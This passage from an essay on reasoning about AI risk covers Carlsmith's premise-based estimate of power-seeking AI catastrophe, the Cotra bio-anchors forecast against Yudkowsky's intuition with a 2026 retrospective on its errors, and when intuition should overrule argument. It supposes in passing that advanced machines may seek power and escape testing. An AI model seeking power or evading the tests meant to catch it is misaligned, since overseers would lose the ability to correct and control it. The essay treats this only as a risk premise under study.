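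A person can still reasonably expect to become somewhat more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. Someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so they put the risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign saying so. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate of the risk will then rise to 10%. Similarly, people who expect advanced AI but think it would probably be safe should worry slightly more with each year that passes without a slowdown, but this shouldn't raise their estimate of the risk from 8% to 50%.

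This assumes that the later feeling will be better informed than the present one, and Carlsmith recognises that it may not be. A person who is afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, and shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith trusts his future self about AI because his future self will have seen more, and he says he would also defer if his future self were less afraid.

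That is reasonable for questions he could answer by seeing a machine. Seeing a brilliant one would be strong evidence that engineers can build it, which is Carlsmith's first premise. It would be much weaker evidence that the machine will seek power or that people will fail to stop it, yet his fear would probably rise as if he had learned about those things too. The 42% in his example depends on the 50%, and expecting to be frightened does not by itself show that 50% is right.

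### Cotra's model against Yudkowsky's hunch

The best-known disagreement between a detailed model and an intuition about AI was over when "transformative" AI, roughly human-level AI, would arrive. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra to estimate this, and she wrote a 169-page report. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), she gave a 10% chance of it arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

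Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system. She used several guesses based on biology, which she called anchors, and weighted them by how plausible she found them. One relied on the computing power of a human brain. Another counted every calculation in every animal brain in our evolutionary history, nearly all of them in nematode worms. She then estimated how fast the available computation would grow as companies spent more, chips became cheaper and researchers found more efficient methods. Her forecast was the date when the available computation would reach the amount required.

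Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach of forecasting AI by comparison with the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1988 and expected strong AI around 2010. Yudkowsky argued that computers and brains use computation too differently for anyone to infer one's requirements from the other's. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find methods that needed less computation and that the model did not include. If the current approach would take until the 2050s, he thought, somebody would probably discover a better one first.

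He would not offer a distribution of dates instead. He wrote that he avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities because he feared the numbers would be "stupider than my intuitions", though he conceded that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050. He had also given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030 in a bet, not entirely seriously. Declining to give numbers may help preserve a good intuition, since people do lose information when they force a feeling into a figure. But it also makes a bad intuition harder to correct, because other people can't inspect its parts and few events could count as evidence against such a vague date.

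Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) looks at where Cotra's model failed. She was roughly right about how much companies would spend and how fast chips would become cheaper, and she correctly assumed that AI would improve mainly because of growing computation. Her largest error was expecting better methods to make each unit of computation about 30% more useful every year, when the gain was closer to 200%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this led the model to predict that effective computation would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it actually grew by a factor of 10.7.

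Cotra's main source was a study of how much less computation later programs needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program. The amount halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She suspected that such a narrow task would exaggerate progress, so she lowered the rate. But most of the easy gains on that task had already been made, and progress at the frontier was faster. She had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

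As a simplified calculation, suppose human-level AI takes a trillion times as much effective computation as people had in 2020. Reaching that would take about 22 years at the model's growth rate, 18 with the rate from the AlexNet study, and 13 with the actual rate of efficiency gains. So a little under half of this error came from Cotra's own adjustment, and the rest from the study. Some readers suspected that she would have adjusted something else if this figure had been right, because her colleagues could accept a date in the 2050s. That is hard to rule out, although she had few studies to choose from.

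Alexander reports that when John Crox put recent measurements into a later version of the model, the result was human-level AI in 2030. That date is also a forecast, so nobody can yet check the original forecast of 2052 against the outcome, but the measured growth rates show that the original model assumed growth that was too slow.

Yudkowsky's hunch therefore seems to have been right about the direction of the error but less accurate about the cause. Alexander thinks no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared, though some readers would count the models introduced in 2024 that reason at length before answering. Yudkowsky also suspected that scaling up the design behind GPT-3 would stop helping much at around the level of GPT-4. Companies have since added other training methods, so the effect of scaling alone was never tested, but larger models of broadly the same kind have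 taken AI well beyond that level.

The most useful critics examined the parts of the model. A blogger known as Nostalgebraist argued that a seemingly complicated calculation depended on one or two numbers, and in passing questioned the estimate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had two more years of data, correctly guessed that this progress would be faster than estimated. He also pointed out that Cotra had used single values for important quantities instead of ranges, which made the model too confident. The model had assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many people now expect.

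Alexander adds that many people who distrusted the model concluded that they could keep expecting nothing unusual. But the model's predicted date could as easily have been too late as too early, and it turned out to be too late.

### When an intuition should overrule an argument

A person who feels that an argument must be wrong but can't find the mistake has to judge how strongly the feeling counts as evidence. Suppose 30% of similar arguments contain a serious hidden error. If the person gets this feeling about 80% of the flawed arguments and only 20% of the sound ones, having it raises the chance of an error to 63%. If the person distrusts anything strange, and so gets the feeling about 70% of the sound ones while still getting it about 80% of the flawed ones, the chance rises only to 33%.

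An intuition can overrule an argument when the intuition comes from practice on similar questions with clear feedback. An engineer who has seen many projects run late should distrust a schedule that has this one finishing early, even if every entry looks reasonable. An intuition can also prevail when the argument's conclusion contradicts something much better established than its premises, as with a proof that 1 equals 2. And when an argument recommends something drastic and irreversible, a strong sense that it is wrong is a good enough reason to wait, unless waiting is itself likely to be disastrous.

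Few intuitions about advanced AI meet the first two conditions. When one conflicts with an argument, it should prompt a search for a faulty premise, as the suspicion that Cotra's date was too late could have done. If a careful search finds none, the argument deserves more weight than before.

People are tempted to apply this rule only to conclusions they dislike. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone worried about AI say, in 2018, that experimental evidence could give them reason for concern, but only theoretical arguments could give them reason for comfort. Sceptics make the same mistake when they demand complete proof of danger but not of safety.

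If Carlsmith may raise his 5% estimate because it feels too low, a sceptic may lower it because it feels too high, unless one of them can show that their intuition is better trained. But each can still say which premise they would change. Carlsmith could reach 10% by raising the third premise from 40% to 80%, and a sceptic could reach 0.5% by lowering it to 4%. They would then disagree about whether developers can build useful machines that don't seek power, and how often tests would catch the ones that do. Researchers can begin to study both questions in present systems.
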